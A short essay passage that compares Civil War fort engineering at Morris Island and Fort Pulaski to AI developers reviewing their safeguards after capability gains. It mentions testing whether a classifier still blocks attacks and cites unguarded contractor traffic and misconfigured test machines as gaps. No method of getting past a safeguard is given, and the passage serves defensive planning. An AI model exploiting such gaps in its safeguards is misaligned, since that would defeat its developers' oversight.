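Gillmore also saw that moving a defence could be cheaper than strengthening it. He would have protected Morris Island with two small enclosed works about two miles apart, each with a few field guns, siege guns and mortars. He thought keeping an enemy off the island was the "simplest and least expensive method".

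After every large gain in ability, AI developers can ask whether their existing defences are still strong enough (materials) and whether anything that was once safe to leave unguarded now needs protection (sites). Testing whether a classifier still blocks enough attacks addresses the question about materials. The question about sites is easier to overlook, and Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic and the misconfigured test machines were both gaps of this kind.

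This advice uses the forts as Franklin used his list, to suggest what to check, so it doesn't depend on AI safeguards failing the way brick does. The timing of the check also matters. Even after Pulaski fell, the engineers' letter proposed adding iron to the forts' walls "whenever it becomes evident" that they could not resist armoured ships without it. At Pulaski, the walls' weakness had become evident to the garrison only about a day before it surrendered.
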